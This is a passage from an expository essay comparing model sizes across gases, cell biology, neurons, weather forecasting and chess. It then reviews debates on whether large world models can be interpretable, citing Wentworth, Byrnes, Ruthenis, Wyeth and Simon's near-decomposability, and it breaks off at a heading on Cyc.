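So a few dozen extra bits extend the range of pressures over which the model is accurate. The model can be this short because pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of collisions. Random variations in the total effect of $N$ collisions are typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its size, which for a litre of air is less than one part in 100 billion.

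But the gas law doesn't give the position of any molecule, so it answers far fewer questions than the full list does. A model written in terms of particles can also be short if it only has to predict pressure. A program could scatter the molecules at random, give them the right average energy and add up their impacts on the walls. Its code would take only about a page, though running it would need an impossible amount of computing. The model shrinks from $10^{24}$ bits to a few hundred because the questions are narrower. The concepts of pressure and temperature mostly save computing time.

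Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) argue in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* that physics has such short theories of large-scale behaviour because that behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of the microscopic parameters and hardly at all on the others.

Diffusion is a simple example. Suppose one particle hops one place left or right at every step, with equal probability. A second particle stays where it is three quarters of the time and otherwise hops two places left or right, with equal probability. After one step, the two are easy to tell apart, because the first has always moved and the second usually hasn't. After 10,000 steps, both are typically about 100 places from where they started, and their probabilities of being at any given place are nearly identical. This is because the two rules have the same average hop (zero) and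 the same average squared hop (one), which are the only features of the rules that matter after many steps.

### Reaction networks in cells

Machta and colleagues say that the same hierarchy of important and unimportant parameters explains why many models outside physics can predict well. Much of the evidence comes from biology. Cells make substances and relay signals through networks of chemical reactions, and biologists model these networks with differential equations that typically have a rate constant for each reaction. These rate constants are hard to measure inside a living cell.

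Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. The models covered processes such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism. For each one, they measured how much the predictions change when the parameters $\theta$ move away from their published values $\theta^*$:

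$$\chi^2(\theta) = \left\langle \left( \frac{y(\theta,t) - y(\theta^*,t)}{\sigma} \right)^2 \right\rangle$$

Here $y$ is the predicted amount of a substance at time $t$, and $\sigma$ is the largest amount of that substance. The angle brackets stand for an average over times, substances and experimental conditions, up to a constant factor. Near $\theta^*$, the second derivatives of $\chi^2$ describe how quickly the predictions change:

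$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial^2 \chi^2}{\partial \log\theta_j \, \partial \log\theta_k}$$

The analysis uses logarithms to compare percentage changes, because the parameters have different units and very different sizes. The eigenvectors of the matrix $H$ are combinations of parameters that affect the predictions independently of each other, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly its combination affects them. Suppose a model has two rate constants and its predictions depend only on their product. Raising both by 1% changes the predictions, so that combination has a large eigenvalue. Raising one by 1% and lowering the other by 1% leaves the product almost unchanged, so that combination has an eigenvalue of zero.

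In all but one of the 17 models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The amount a combination can change without affecting the predictions is proportional to one over the square root of its eigenvalue, so the least important combination could change over 1,000 times as much as the most important. If the most important one has to be right to within 1%, the least important could be wrong by a factor of about 20,000, assuming the approximation holds that far from $\theta^*$. Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models sloppy.

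They tested the consequences on a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Brown and colleagues had earlier fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fitting, the plausible range for every parameter still covered more than a factor of 50. The model nevertheless made precise predictions about what would happen when experimenters interfered with the cells, and experiments confirmed some of them.

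Measuring the parameters one at a time would be much less efficient for getting such predictions. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that every measurement would have to be very precise, and that a single poorly measured parameter could make a prediction useless. Fitting the whole model at once determines the combinations of parameters that matter and leaves the others uncertain.

Sloppiness shortens the description of a model, but not necessarily by much. The eigenvalues were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between important and unimportant combinations. Suppose the most important of 48 combinations needs ten bits and the least important none, with the others spread evenly between them. The average is five bits, so the total is about 240, compared with 480 if every parameter had ten bits. The sender and receiver can both use the equations to list the settings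 that lead to different predictions, so the sender only has to give a setting's number on that list. The equations still have to be stated, and sloppiness in the parameters does not shorten them.

Gutenkunst and colleagues found that most of the eigenvectors mix many parameters, which makes them a poor guide to what to leave out of the equations. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes a different method for shortening the equations, which treats the predictions a model can make as points on a surface. For a sloppy model, this surface is long in some directions and extremely thin in others. Replacing it with one of its edges in a thin direction gives a model with fewer parameters and nearly the same predictions.

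At an edge, some of the parameters typically become zero or infinite. Suppose an enzyme binds a substance at rate $k_1$, releases it unchanged at rate $k_2$ and converts it into a product at rate $k_3$. If binding and release are both much faster than conversion, doubling $k_1$ and $k_2$ together has almost no effect on how fast the product forms. Letting both become infinite while keeping their ratio fixed then leaves two constants, $k_1/k_2$ and $k_3$, instead of three. Biochemists have used this simplification for over a century, and the method of Transtrum and colleagues is a way to search for others like it.

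Transtrum and colleagues suggest that the complex world is understandable because simple theories of large-scale behaviour are hidden inside complicated small-scale processes. Their results support this for a fixed set of questions, but a mechanism that hardly affects one experiment can control the outcome of another. *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) found that choosing complementary experiments to determine more of the parameters can make omitted details important, so that the model no longer fits the data. A reduced model can therefore be accurate for the experiments used to build it and fail on the next one. The time at which one observes the system also matters. According to *Numerical parameter space compression and its application to microtubule dynamic instability* (2018), which studied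 the protein fibres that give cells their shape, a few effective parameters are expected to govern what one observes at any given time.

Biologists have also used sloppiness as a reason to build larger models. *A kinetic mathematical model of comprehensive iron metabolism*, a paper on how a yeast cell handles iron, cites Gutenkunst and colleagues to support its claim that a model with many uncertain rate constants can still be worth building.

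The largest models of this kind simulate an entire cell. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The model had 28 submodels for processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, and more than 1,900 parameters taken from experiments. Each submodel used whatever mathematics suited its process. The program ran all 28 for one second of simulated time, combined the results, and then repeated these steps.

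The whole-cell model's 1,900 parameters take about 19,000 bits at ten bits each. The bacterium's DNA has 580,000 letters, which take about 1.2 million bits at two bits each, and the program code adds more. The total is far less than a billion bits, but the model reproduces only some of the cell's behaviour, and a human cell has about 10,000 times as much DNA. The 17 sloppy models don't show how far a whole-cell model could shrink, because the largest had roughly a tenth as many parameters and each covered a much narrower range of questions.

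### One neuron

The cleanest comparison is for a single nerve cell, or neuron, because researchers used the same data and standard of accuracy for several kinds of model. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes a 2021 study in which Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the cell's branches into many short pieces and solves thousands of differential equations for the electrical currents in them. The simulated cell receives signals at more than a thousand points and produces spikes, the brief electrical pulses that a real neuron sends to other neurons.

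The networks had to predict in which milliseconds the neuron would spike. Their accuracy was the chance that a network gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The first network that met the researchers' standard had seven layers of 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It scored 0.991 and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation. The researchers later found other networks that did about as well, and they put the depth needed at five to eight layers.

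Beniaguev and his co-authors then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron. These receptors let in more current when the surrounding piece of the cell is already active, so signals that arrive close together strengthen each other. Without the receptors, a network with a single layer of 128 units reached the same accuracy. One unit was enough to model a textbook neuron that adds up its inputs and gives older ones less weight. The researchers concluded that the neuron's complexity comes mainly from the interaction between these receptors and the shape of its branches, and proposed using the method to measure the complexity of any type of neuron.

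Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the seven-layer network was large because its building blocks did not suit the task. That network had to look through a window of past inputs every time it made a prediction. They built a model called ELM, which instead keeps about 20 running memories that fade at different rates, and updates them with a small network as new inputs arrive. A later version, Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring inputs on the same branch of the neuron. These are the sizes at which each kind of model reached the 2021 standard:

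| Building blocks | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Layers that scan a window of past inputs | About 10 million |
| LSTM, a general-purpose network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM, with fading memories | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM, which also adds up inputs by branch | 8,000 |

Changing the concepts made the model over 1,000 times smaller with no loss of accuracy by this measure. Most of the reduction came from giving the model a memory, and summing its inputs by branch made it about seven times smaller again. One Branch-ELM with 5,329 parameters scored above 0.991.

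Unlike the larger models, Branch-ELM needs information about which inputs are neighbours. Spieler and colleagues found that it did worse when they ignored this layout. The layout therefore has to count towards the model's size, but it adds less than a tenth. Specifying the order of the 1,278 inputs takes at most $\log_2(1278!)$, or about 11,000 bits, while the 8,000 parameters take about 130,000 bits at 16 bits each.

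The ten million parameters in the 2021 network mostly reflected how poorly the network's parts suited a cortical neuron, rather than how complicated the neuron is. The finding about NMDA receptors is more reliable because it comes from comparing networks of similar kinds, but the size of the difference might change with better-suited parts.

Even 130,000 bits may be more than the shortest model needs. All four networks imitate a simulation, which can itself be described by the shape of the branches and some equations for the currents. If a few numbers describe each of about a thousand pieces, the shape takes only tens of thousands of bits. The simulation is slower than the networks, though. None of these figures measures how well the simulation matches the living cell.

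A small model of one neuron also does not guarantee a small model of a brain. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) connects ELM neurons into networks and writes the total number of parameters as

$$P = N(k_e + k_c)$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $k_e$ the number of parameters inside each one and $k_c$ the number for its connections. In a brain, neurons of the same type could share the first kind. Beniaguev puts the number of types at several hundred, so models of 300 types at 130,000 bits each would take about 40 million bits in total. The connections are a bigger problem. He estimates that a cortical neuron connects to roughly 10,000 of the 100,000 or so nerve fibres within its reach. Stating which ones takes up to 47,000 bits per neuron, or 47 billion bits for a million neurons. Much of that wiring may follow rules or have little effect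 on behaviour, in which case a model could leave it out, but better models of single neurons won't tell us how much.

### Weather

The equations that govern the atmosphere fit on a page. They describe how air moves on a rotating planet, warms and cools, and carries water. A weather forecasting program is typically on the order of a million lines, or about 320 million bits before compression at 40 characters a line. It is this long partly because clouds, turbulence and many other processes are too small for its grid, so forecasters add approximate rules for each of them.

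Learned forecasters replace these equations with a neural network trained on past weather. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced one of the best known, from Google DeepMind. The model takes less than a minute to predict hundreds of variables around the globe for the next ten days, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. It significantly outperformed the most accurate conventional single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures.

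GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, or about 590 million bits at 16 bits each. This is the same order of magnitude as the conventional program, and both figures are so rough that either could be the larger of the two after compression. GraphCast's main practical advantage is speed, since a conventional forecast takes far longer on a supercomputer. A few compact laws have not replaced the approximate rules for clouds and turbulence.

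Both kinds of forecaster also need the initial state of the weather as input. GraphCast uses two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart. Its grid has about a million points with 227 values at each, so the two states contain some 470 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take 7.5 billion bits, more than ten times as much as the network, though neighbouring values are similar and would compress well. These states count as part of the model if someone asks only for the weather in Paris next Tuesday, but not if they ask how a given state of the atmosphere will develop, since they then supply the state with the question.

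The learned forecasters get these states from conventional forecasting models. No instrument measures the whole atmosphere, so weather centres combine scattered observations with a short forecast from a physics-based model. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made this way. Its training data covered 1979 to 2017 at four states a day, which is about 57,000 states and 13 trillion numbers. *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Hierarchical Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a forecaster that works on a much coarser grid and also starts every forecast from ERA5, in both training and testing.

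Later systems have kept this arrangement. Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a learned forecaster, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, and both start from the same reconstructed state. Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, produces many possible forecasts from one starting point, so users can estimate how uncertain the weather is.

The finished network doesn't need its training data, so those 13 trillion numbers don't count towards its size. But the physics-based model helped to produce all of that data, so the comparison is not between two independent descriptions of the weather. GraphCast also covers a narrower range of questions. A physics-based program can be adapted to a planet with twice as much carbon dioxide, but GraphCast's training data comes only from recent decades and contains no examples of such a climate.

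### Chess

The rules of chess take at most a few kilobytes of code, and they determine the best move in every position. A short program could find that move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. But there are more than $10^{40}$ legal positions, so no computer could finish. Practical programs look ahead a limited number of moves and then estimate who is winning. They differ in how far they look ahead and how much chess knowledge they use in the estimate.

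Chess programs have Elo ratings, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (2026) warns that ratings from different groups of players are not comparable, even though they use the same units. The figures below are therefore comparable only within each table or test.

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) measured how a chess network's strength depends on how much computing it uses. The network has 6.32 million parameters, or about 100 million bits at 16 bits each. It gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The program can simply play the move with the highest probability, or it can search first, using the network to explore possible continuations and revising its choice as it finds good replies.

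| Searches per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The model is the same size in every row, so the gain of almost 1,600 points comes entirely from more computation. Each tenfold increase in computation adds fewer points than the one before. At the highest setting, the program takes an estimated five seconds or less per move.

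Larger networks can replace some of this search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks that do not look ahead to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. They took positions from ten million human games and used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in each position, which would have taken one computer more than 8,800 days. Memorising these evaluations would not have been enough, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

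| Player | Parameters | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network | 9 million | No | 2,025 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 270 million | No | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, choosing by estimated result | 27.6 million | No | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero | 27.6 million | 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | Not given | Yes | 2,711 |

Making the network 30 times larger added about 270 points, while giving AlphaZero's network 400 simulations added nearly 480. With search, AlphaZero beat the largest network despite having about a tenth as many parameters. The two needed roughly similar amounts of computing. By one estimate, AlphaZero's 400 simulations take about 700 billion arithmetic operations, and the largest network takes about 430 billion because it assesses each legal move separately.

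Ruoss and colleagues did not match Stockfish's strength, and they don't know whether larger networks would. Their largest network reached grandmaster level against people in fast online games, with a rating of 2,895, but its rating against other programs was only 2,299. It also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. It could rate several moves as certain to win, and because it stored no plan from one move to the next, it might alternate between them. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the player still used some search.

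Knowledge stored in a network can sometimes replace more search than a computer could practically do. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which the losing side built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces the opponent cannot break through. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as an easy win for the other side. A network with 243 million parameters correctly evaluated the position as a draw without searching.

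Better concepts also make these networks smaller. In language, nearby words usually matter most to each other, and standard transformer designs reflect this. On a chessboard, a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner, so distance is a poor guide to which squares matter to each other. Monroe and Chalmers gave their networks a more flexible way to represent how two squares relate. This raised the share of moves predicted correctly by 1.8 percentage points over the simplest alternative, slightly more than the gain of about 1.5 points from doubling the network's size.

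Their complete design made a larger difference. None of these players searches ahead:

| Player | Parameters | Operations per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, choosing the most probable move | 27.6 million | 1.8 billion | 1,620 |
| Monroe and Chalmers's small network | 6 million | 0.2 billion | 2,105 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 270 million | 427 billion | 2,299 |
| Monroe and Chalmers's large network | 243 million | 12.8 billion | 2,347 |

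The small network is much stronger than AlphaZero's, with less than a quarter of the parameters and about an eighth of the computation. The large one plays about as well as Ruoss and colleagues' largest network with a thirtieth of the computation, but it has nearly as many parameters. The training data also differed, so the design of the networks may not account for all of the improvement.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *Chessformer* by letting the relations between squares change with the position. This added over 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. They also trained networks to predict human moves, which the rules do not determine. Their network with five million parameters predicted 55.4% of moves, and their network with 79 million predicted 57.1%. An earlier network with 355 million parameters predicted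 55.7%, so it was much larger than its accuracy required.

The strongest chess programs combine search with networks chosen for speed. Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a hand-written formula based on features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, in well under a megabyte of code. It then adopted a network with about 10.5 million parameters. Nearly all of them are in a first layer that works like a large table, and a move changes only a few of the entries in use. After updating those, the program needs only about 17,000 multiplications to evaluate a position, thousands of times fewer than the smallest transformer above. The network made Stockfish considerably stronger, so in this case a larger model outperformed a smaller one written in concepts that people had refined for decades. As Ruoss and colleagues note, the network was trained on evaluations from an earlier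 version of Stockfish that used those human concepts.

On at least one rating list, Stockfish, which searches with a fast network, is still rated above Leela Chess Zero, which searches with a slow one. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their ratings in April 2026 as 3,652 and 3,444. But Leela's networks play much better than Stockfish's when neither uses search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level by always playing its first choice of move.

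None of these networks shows that good chess needs a large model. The weights of Braun's network, like AlphaZero's, came from the rules of chess and a short training program. Training Braun's network took two and a half days on eight graphics processors. GraphCast's weights have no such short source, unless a physics-based model and the observations that keep it accurate count as one.

### How the cases compare

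Better concepts clearly made the model smaller for the neuron, for predicting human chess moves and for playing chess without search. For chess with search, model size and computation can partly replace each other. The gas has a tiny model because the questions asked about it are narrow, and the weather models show no clear change in size. The bit counts below assume 16 bits per network parameter, ten bits per rate constant and 30 bits per coordinate or velocity.

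| System | One model | Another model | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Every molecule, $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ bits | Gas law, a few hundred bits | Narrower questions |
| Growth-factor signals | 48 equally precise constants, 480 bits | Precision only where it matters, about 240 bits | Lower precision for unimportant combinations |
| Bacterial cell | 28 submodels and over 1,900 parameters | None of similar scope to compare | Neither concepts nor computing tested |
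| Cortical neuron | Scanning layers, 160 million bits | Branch-ELM, 140,000 bits with the layout | Better concepts |
| Weather | Physics-based code, roughly 320 million bits | GraphCast, 590 million bits | No clear change in size, but much less computing per forecast |
| Chess, best moves | 270 million parameters without search | 27.6 million parameters with 400 simulations | Search in place of size, with somewhat more computing |
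| Chess, human moves | 355 million parameters, 55.7% correct | 5 million parameters, 55.4% correct | Better concepts, with slightly lower accuracy |

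## Whether a large model must also be unintelligible

Branch-ELM is over 1,000 times smaller than the first network that imitated the same neuron, but it is still a list of thousands of unnamed numbers. Making a model smaller therefore doesn't necessarily make it readable. A large model may be readable if it is modular, meaning that people can understand each part mostly without the others. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, largely on the forum LessWrong, where some hoped to replace neural networks with something easier to inspect.

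### What labels contribute

John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* compares neural networks with a labelled causal diagram of rain, sprinklers and wet pavement. He points out that the same diagram, with identical mathematics, could describe his sleep. The season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what each part corresponds to in the world, and a variable labelled "tree" needs as much checking as a neuron that seems to detect trees. He later extended the argument to ordinary software, where variables often come to hold something other than what their names suggest, which causes many bugs.

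Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming (writing statistical models as programs), replied that a model's structure can be readable even when its names are not. For example, some systems model a series of measurements by combining ready-made parts, such as a steady trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. If the finished program is a trend plus a cycle, a reader can tell that the ups and downs will repeat, whatever the variables are called. Tan also expected language models to help supply missing names, as they already did for code with scrambled variable names.

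Names may even be easier to recover in a large model than in a small one. Shannon's 1949 work on secret codes suggests why. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, so it has $26!$ possible keys, or about 88 bits. Each letter of the message supplies roughly 3.2 bits of evidence about the key, because English is so predictable. After about

$$\frac{88}{3.2} \approx 28$$

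letters, usually only one key gives sensible English. A diagram with five nodes is like a three-letter message and fits sleep as well as it fits sprinklers. A million connected variables might fit only one part of the world. But a codebreaker has to know English, and someone reading an unlabelled model would need to know a lot about its subject already. This method would not help with concepts that no human has.

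### Five nodes or a trillion

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth about labels but thought his title overstated the point. Byrnes found it plausible that a probabilistic model could do the same job as a network while using far fewer unlabelled parameters. A model with 5 parameters would obviously be easier to read than one with 5,000, but nobody could read a model with a trillion parameters, let alone a quadrillion. He expected a model of the whole world to be closer to the trillion-parameter case, because it has to cover the colour of tyres, rules about what to wear and tricks for solving mathematical problems.

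Byrnes returned to the point in 2025, arguing that if programmers write "tyres are usually black" and every similar fact into an AI's source code, the code will be enormous. If they leave such facts out, the code has to be an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm may be short and clear, as the one that trained GPT-3 was, but what it learns is hard to read.

Tan answered with examples of large models that are useful and readable: the Unity game engine; Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. No single person understands the whole of any of them. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, is a better example of sheer size, with about 40 million lines of source code that take up over a billion bits even after ordinary compression. Thousands of programmers maintain it, each working on a small part.

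So a billion-bit description can be readable in pieces, but people built the kernel and divided it up to suit themselves. The simulators also cover narrow subjects. GLEAMviz combines a few equations for contagion with large tables of where people live and how they travel. The tables are easy to read because, as in a telephone directory, every entry has the same format and stands on its own. Byrnes doubted that a model of everything would be readable in this way. He was unsure how anyone would put English names on the hunches of a physicist thinking about mathematics.

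### Does the difficulty come from the subject?

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that the difficulty of understanding neural networks comes from what they model rather than from the networks themselves. Language covers everything that exists, might exist or could not exist, so any model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would have to represent a large part of the world. 1a3orn predicted with high confidence that such a model would at first be as hard to understand as GPT-4. 1a3orn added that matrices are the easiest to inspect of all the known ways to build a generally intelligent system. Brains are much harder to inspect, because their neurons fire at irregular times and even the strength of a connection is hard to measure.

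One commenter replied by imagining that a huge team of skilled programmers had written a ChatGPT equivalent by hand in Python. It would contain a chess engine, an algebra package, a procedure for checking rhymes and a long list of facts. If somebody edited the list to move penguins from Antarctica to Canada, penguins would appear in the program's poems about Canada and disappear from those about Antarctica. The program would be very large, perhaps larger than the network, but people could find their way around it. The commenter asked whether anyone could build such a program, but did not claim that they could.

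Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, agreed with 1a3orn that an inherently readable alternative was unlikely. But he objected to the suggestion that networks are hard to understand only because the systems they model are complex. Networks add confusion of their own, for example by storing more concepts than they have neurons.

The evidence from arithmetic supports Nanda. Addition has a rule that takes under 100 bits, yet Llama3-8B adds using thousands of rules of thumb, so the difficulty of understanding it cannot come from addition itself. For facts such as birthdays, 1a3orn is right that any accurate model must contain them. Having many facts to contain makes a model long, but people can still read it one part at a time if its parts depend only weakly on each other.

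### Thane Ruthenis's case for order

Thane Ruthenis made a detailed case for readable models in *Research Agenda* (September 2025). It proposes a process that would compress a large body of data into a model of the world written in code that people can read. In an earlier essay, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis expected an AI's knowledge of the world to form a separate module made up of many smaller modules in a consistent format. The 2025 proposal aims to produce such a model directly.

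Ruthenis starts from the observation that people can reason about cells, companies and economies even though they can hold only a few things in mind at once. They do this by dividing a thing into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. They can also work from the whole to a part. To predict how a recession will affect one company, an analyst can work down from the national economy to that company without modelling every other company on the way. Ruthenis infers that the world itself divides into "locally simple" steps, each easy to understand once one knows the steps before it.

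The next claim is that the shortest complete description of the world would have this layered form. The reasoning uses a standard formula for the information in two variables:

$$H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

Here $H$ is the average number of bits needed to state a variable, and $I$ is the number of bits the two variables share. Suppose two thermometers in a room each give a reading that takes ten bits to record, and eight of those bits are shared. Recording the readings separately takes 20 bits. Recording the room's temperature once, in eight bits, and then a two-bit correction for each thermometer takes 12. Saving space has produced a higher-level concept, the temperature of the room. Ruthenis expects the same to happen at every level, from molecules to nations.

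The process would measure the model's length in a language people can read, such as Python. If the best concepts were not already in Python, the model would have to define them in Python first. Ruthenis argues that the shortest definitions would be chains of simple steps. A neural network would be a long definition of a concept, because every weight would add to the length.

This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. The Python code for running a neural network takes only a few lines, and the rest is a long list of numbers. If the world contains billions of bits of independent facts, every model has to include them somehow, and counting bits gives no reason to prefer a clear layout to an obscure one of equal length. Ruthenis also relies on the fact that a translator between two programming languages has a fixed length, but this does not make the translation readable. For example,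 a program that runs the network counts as a "translation" of it into Python.

A critic cited Legg's theorem that a very general predictor must be complex. Ruthenis replied that something complex need not be an inseparable mess. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they look up only the article they want. This is a good answer to the theorem, which concerns only length. The example is also large enough to matter, since the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia take about 860 million bits even after the best compression.

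Wikipedia is less convincing as an analogy for an accurate model. A model that predicts a conversation has to combine its parts to produce the prediction. Wikipedia's articles don't have to produce a prediction together, and the reader supplies the knowledge of language and the world needed to combine them.

### Nearly decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon described when a large system can be understood in parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently over a short time, and over a longer time depends on the others only through a few overall quantities.

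His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room even out quickly, while the rooms take much longer to even out with each other. Predicting a room's temperature a day later requires the average temperatures of the neighbouring rooms but not the temperature of every cubicle in them.

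This can shorten a model considerably. If each of 1,000 cubicles can affect every other one in its own way, a full description needs $1000 \times 999$, or 999,000, numbers. If the cubicles form 100 rooms of ten, and rooms affect each other only through their averages, it needs

$$100 \times 10 \times 9 + 100 \times 99 = 18{,}900$$

numbers. The modular description is about 50 times shorter, and a reader can study one room at a time using ten cubicles and 99 averages.

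Simon thought that most complex systems in nature have such a hierarchy, because systems made of stable parts form much faster. He compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. One builds stable units of ten pieces, then combines them. The other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted, and he has to start again. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a piece is added, the second watchmaker takes thousands of times as long.

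He also noticed that the systems in this evidence may not be a fair sample, because complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape people's observation and understanding. A critic of Ruthenis raised a similar problem in 2025, arguing that science is a collective effort and so can accumulate only what one person can explain to another. A researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying may be just as important, but it never gets into textbooks.

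The same critic denied that people can read their own models of the world. Most people can't explain how they ride a bicycle, and knowing how to use one hand doesn't let them use the other equally well. They speak grammatically for years before a teacher tells them any rules. Ruthenis answered that people can state an enormous amount of what they know, including every concept they consciously use and all of science and technology. Both points are probably right. Human knowledge shows that some of the world has a readable model, but that part may not be accurate enough on its own to match a language model.

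Nobody has measured how nearly decomposable a complete model of language would be. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, are easy to separate because they hardly affect anything else. But the choice of the next word can depend at once on grammar, the topic, the speaker's mood and physical facts such as what fits inside a suitcase. These influences might still combine through a few summaries, as the rooms do through their average temperatures, or each might depend on the details of all the others.

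### When the shortest description is tangled

A modular description can be much shorter than a list of every interaction and still be longer than the shortest description. For example, encoding three decimal digits separately in binary takes four bits each, or 12 in total, while a single code for all 1,000 combinations takes ten. In the shorter code, no digit has its own group of bits from which a reader could recover it. The digits are unrelated, and the code combines them only to save space.

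Reusing material shortens a program but can also make it harder to understand. Suppose two parts of a program take 1,000 bits each and have 400 bits in common. Storing the common portion once reduces the total from 2,000 bits to 1,600, plus a few references. Sharing one routine between two parts usually makes the program clearer. But when a million parts reuse fragments of each other wherever that saves a few bits, a reader has to follow references across the whole program to understand any part of it, and a change in one place can have effects almost anywhere.

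Cole Wyeth, in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, took this to its limit in 2025. A completely compressed object looks like noise. This follows from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. Let $p^*$ be the shortest program that prints $x$. If $p^*$ itself had a much shorter description, that description plus a fixed instruction to unpack and run it would be an even shorter program for $x$. So for some constant $c$,

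$$K(p^*) \ge |p^*| - c$$

and the program has almost no patterns left for a reader to use. Wyeth thinks a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but expects it to learn and rewrite itself until it too looks like noise.

A program that looks like noise may still be readable once it is unpacked. Readable source code, for example, looks like noise when it is compressed into a zip file. The shortest model might unpack into orderly code, or into something just as obscure.

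For very small programs, we can find the shortest version and check whether it is intelligible. In 1987 Henry Massalin wrote a program that searched for the shortest machine code for simple functions by trying every sequence of instructions in order of length. One function gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A programmer would normally write it with two comparisons, but Massalin's search found a version with four instructions and no comparisons. One instruction negates a number that the program never uses again, only for the effect on a one-bit flag. The code is correct, but it is very hard to see why without working through every case.

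Other evidence favours Ruthenis. In 2013, Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson used simulated evolution to produce small networks that recognised patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. When selection rewarded only accuracy, the networks rarely separated the two halves. When it also penalised connections, networks with separate modules evolved much more often. Describing a connection takes bits, so a preference for short descriptions also favours modular networks, at least when the task itself divides neatly.

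These results suggest that mild pressure to shorten a model can help organise it, but removing the last few bits can make it obscure. Ruthenis expects some of this obscurity and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it. The claim worth defending is therefore that some readable model is not much longer than the shortest one. Encoding the three digits separately, for instance, makes the code only 20% longer. Even a readable model twice as long as necessary would be a good answer to anyone who thinks that accurate models have to be unreadable.

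Another objection is that, with unlimited computing time, the shortest description of the world's history might be its basic laws and starting state, with no mention of cells or nations. Higher-level concepts would then only make the description longer. A commenter put this to Ruthenis in 2025, and Ruthenis agreed that it was a real gap in the argument. The reply that followed was that small differences grow in a chaotic system, so predicting further ahead requires more digits of the starting state. If errors double at every step, each further step requires one more bit. Describing later high-level events might be a more compact way to supply those bits.

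The reply is speculative, and the commenter was not fully persuaded. If the extra digits are just noise, the laws alone would still be the best statement of the structure. A limit on computing time is a better defence of high-level concepts, because nobody can run the laws of physics on a whole society. But a time limit also pushes models towards disorder. Wyeth mentions Manuel Blum's theorem that some tasks have no fastest program. For any program that does such a task, another is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. In the usual construction, the faster programs store answers that the slower ones must work out, so each gain in speed adds more unexplained answers to a table. Blum's tasks are artificial, and Wyeth offers the comparison only as an intuition.

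### Cyc

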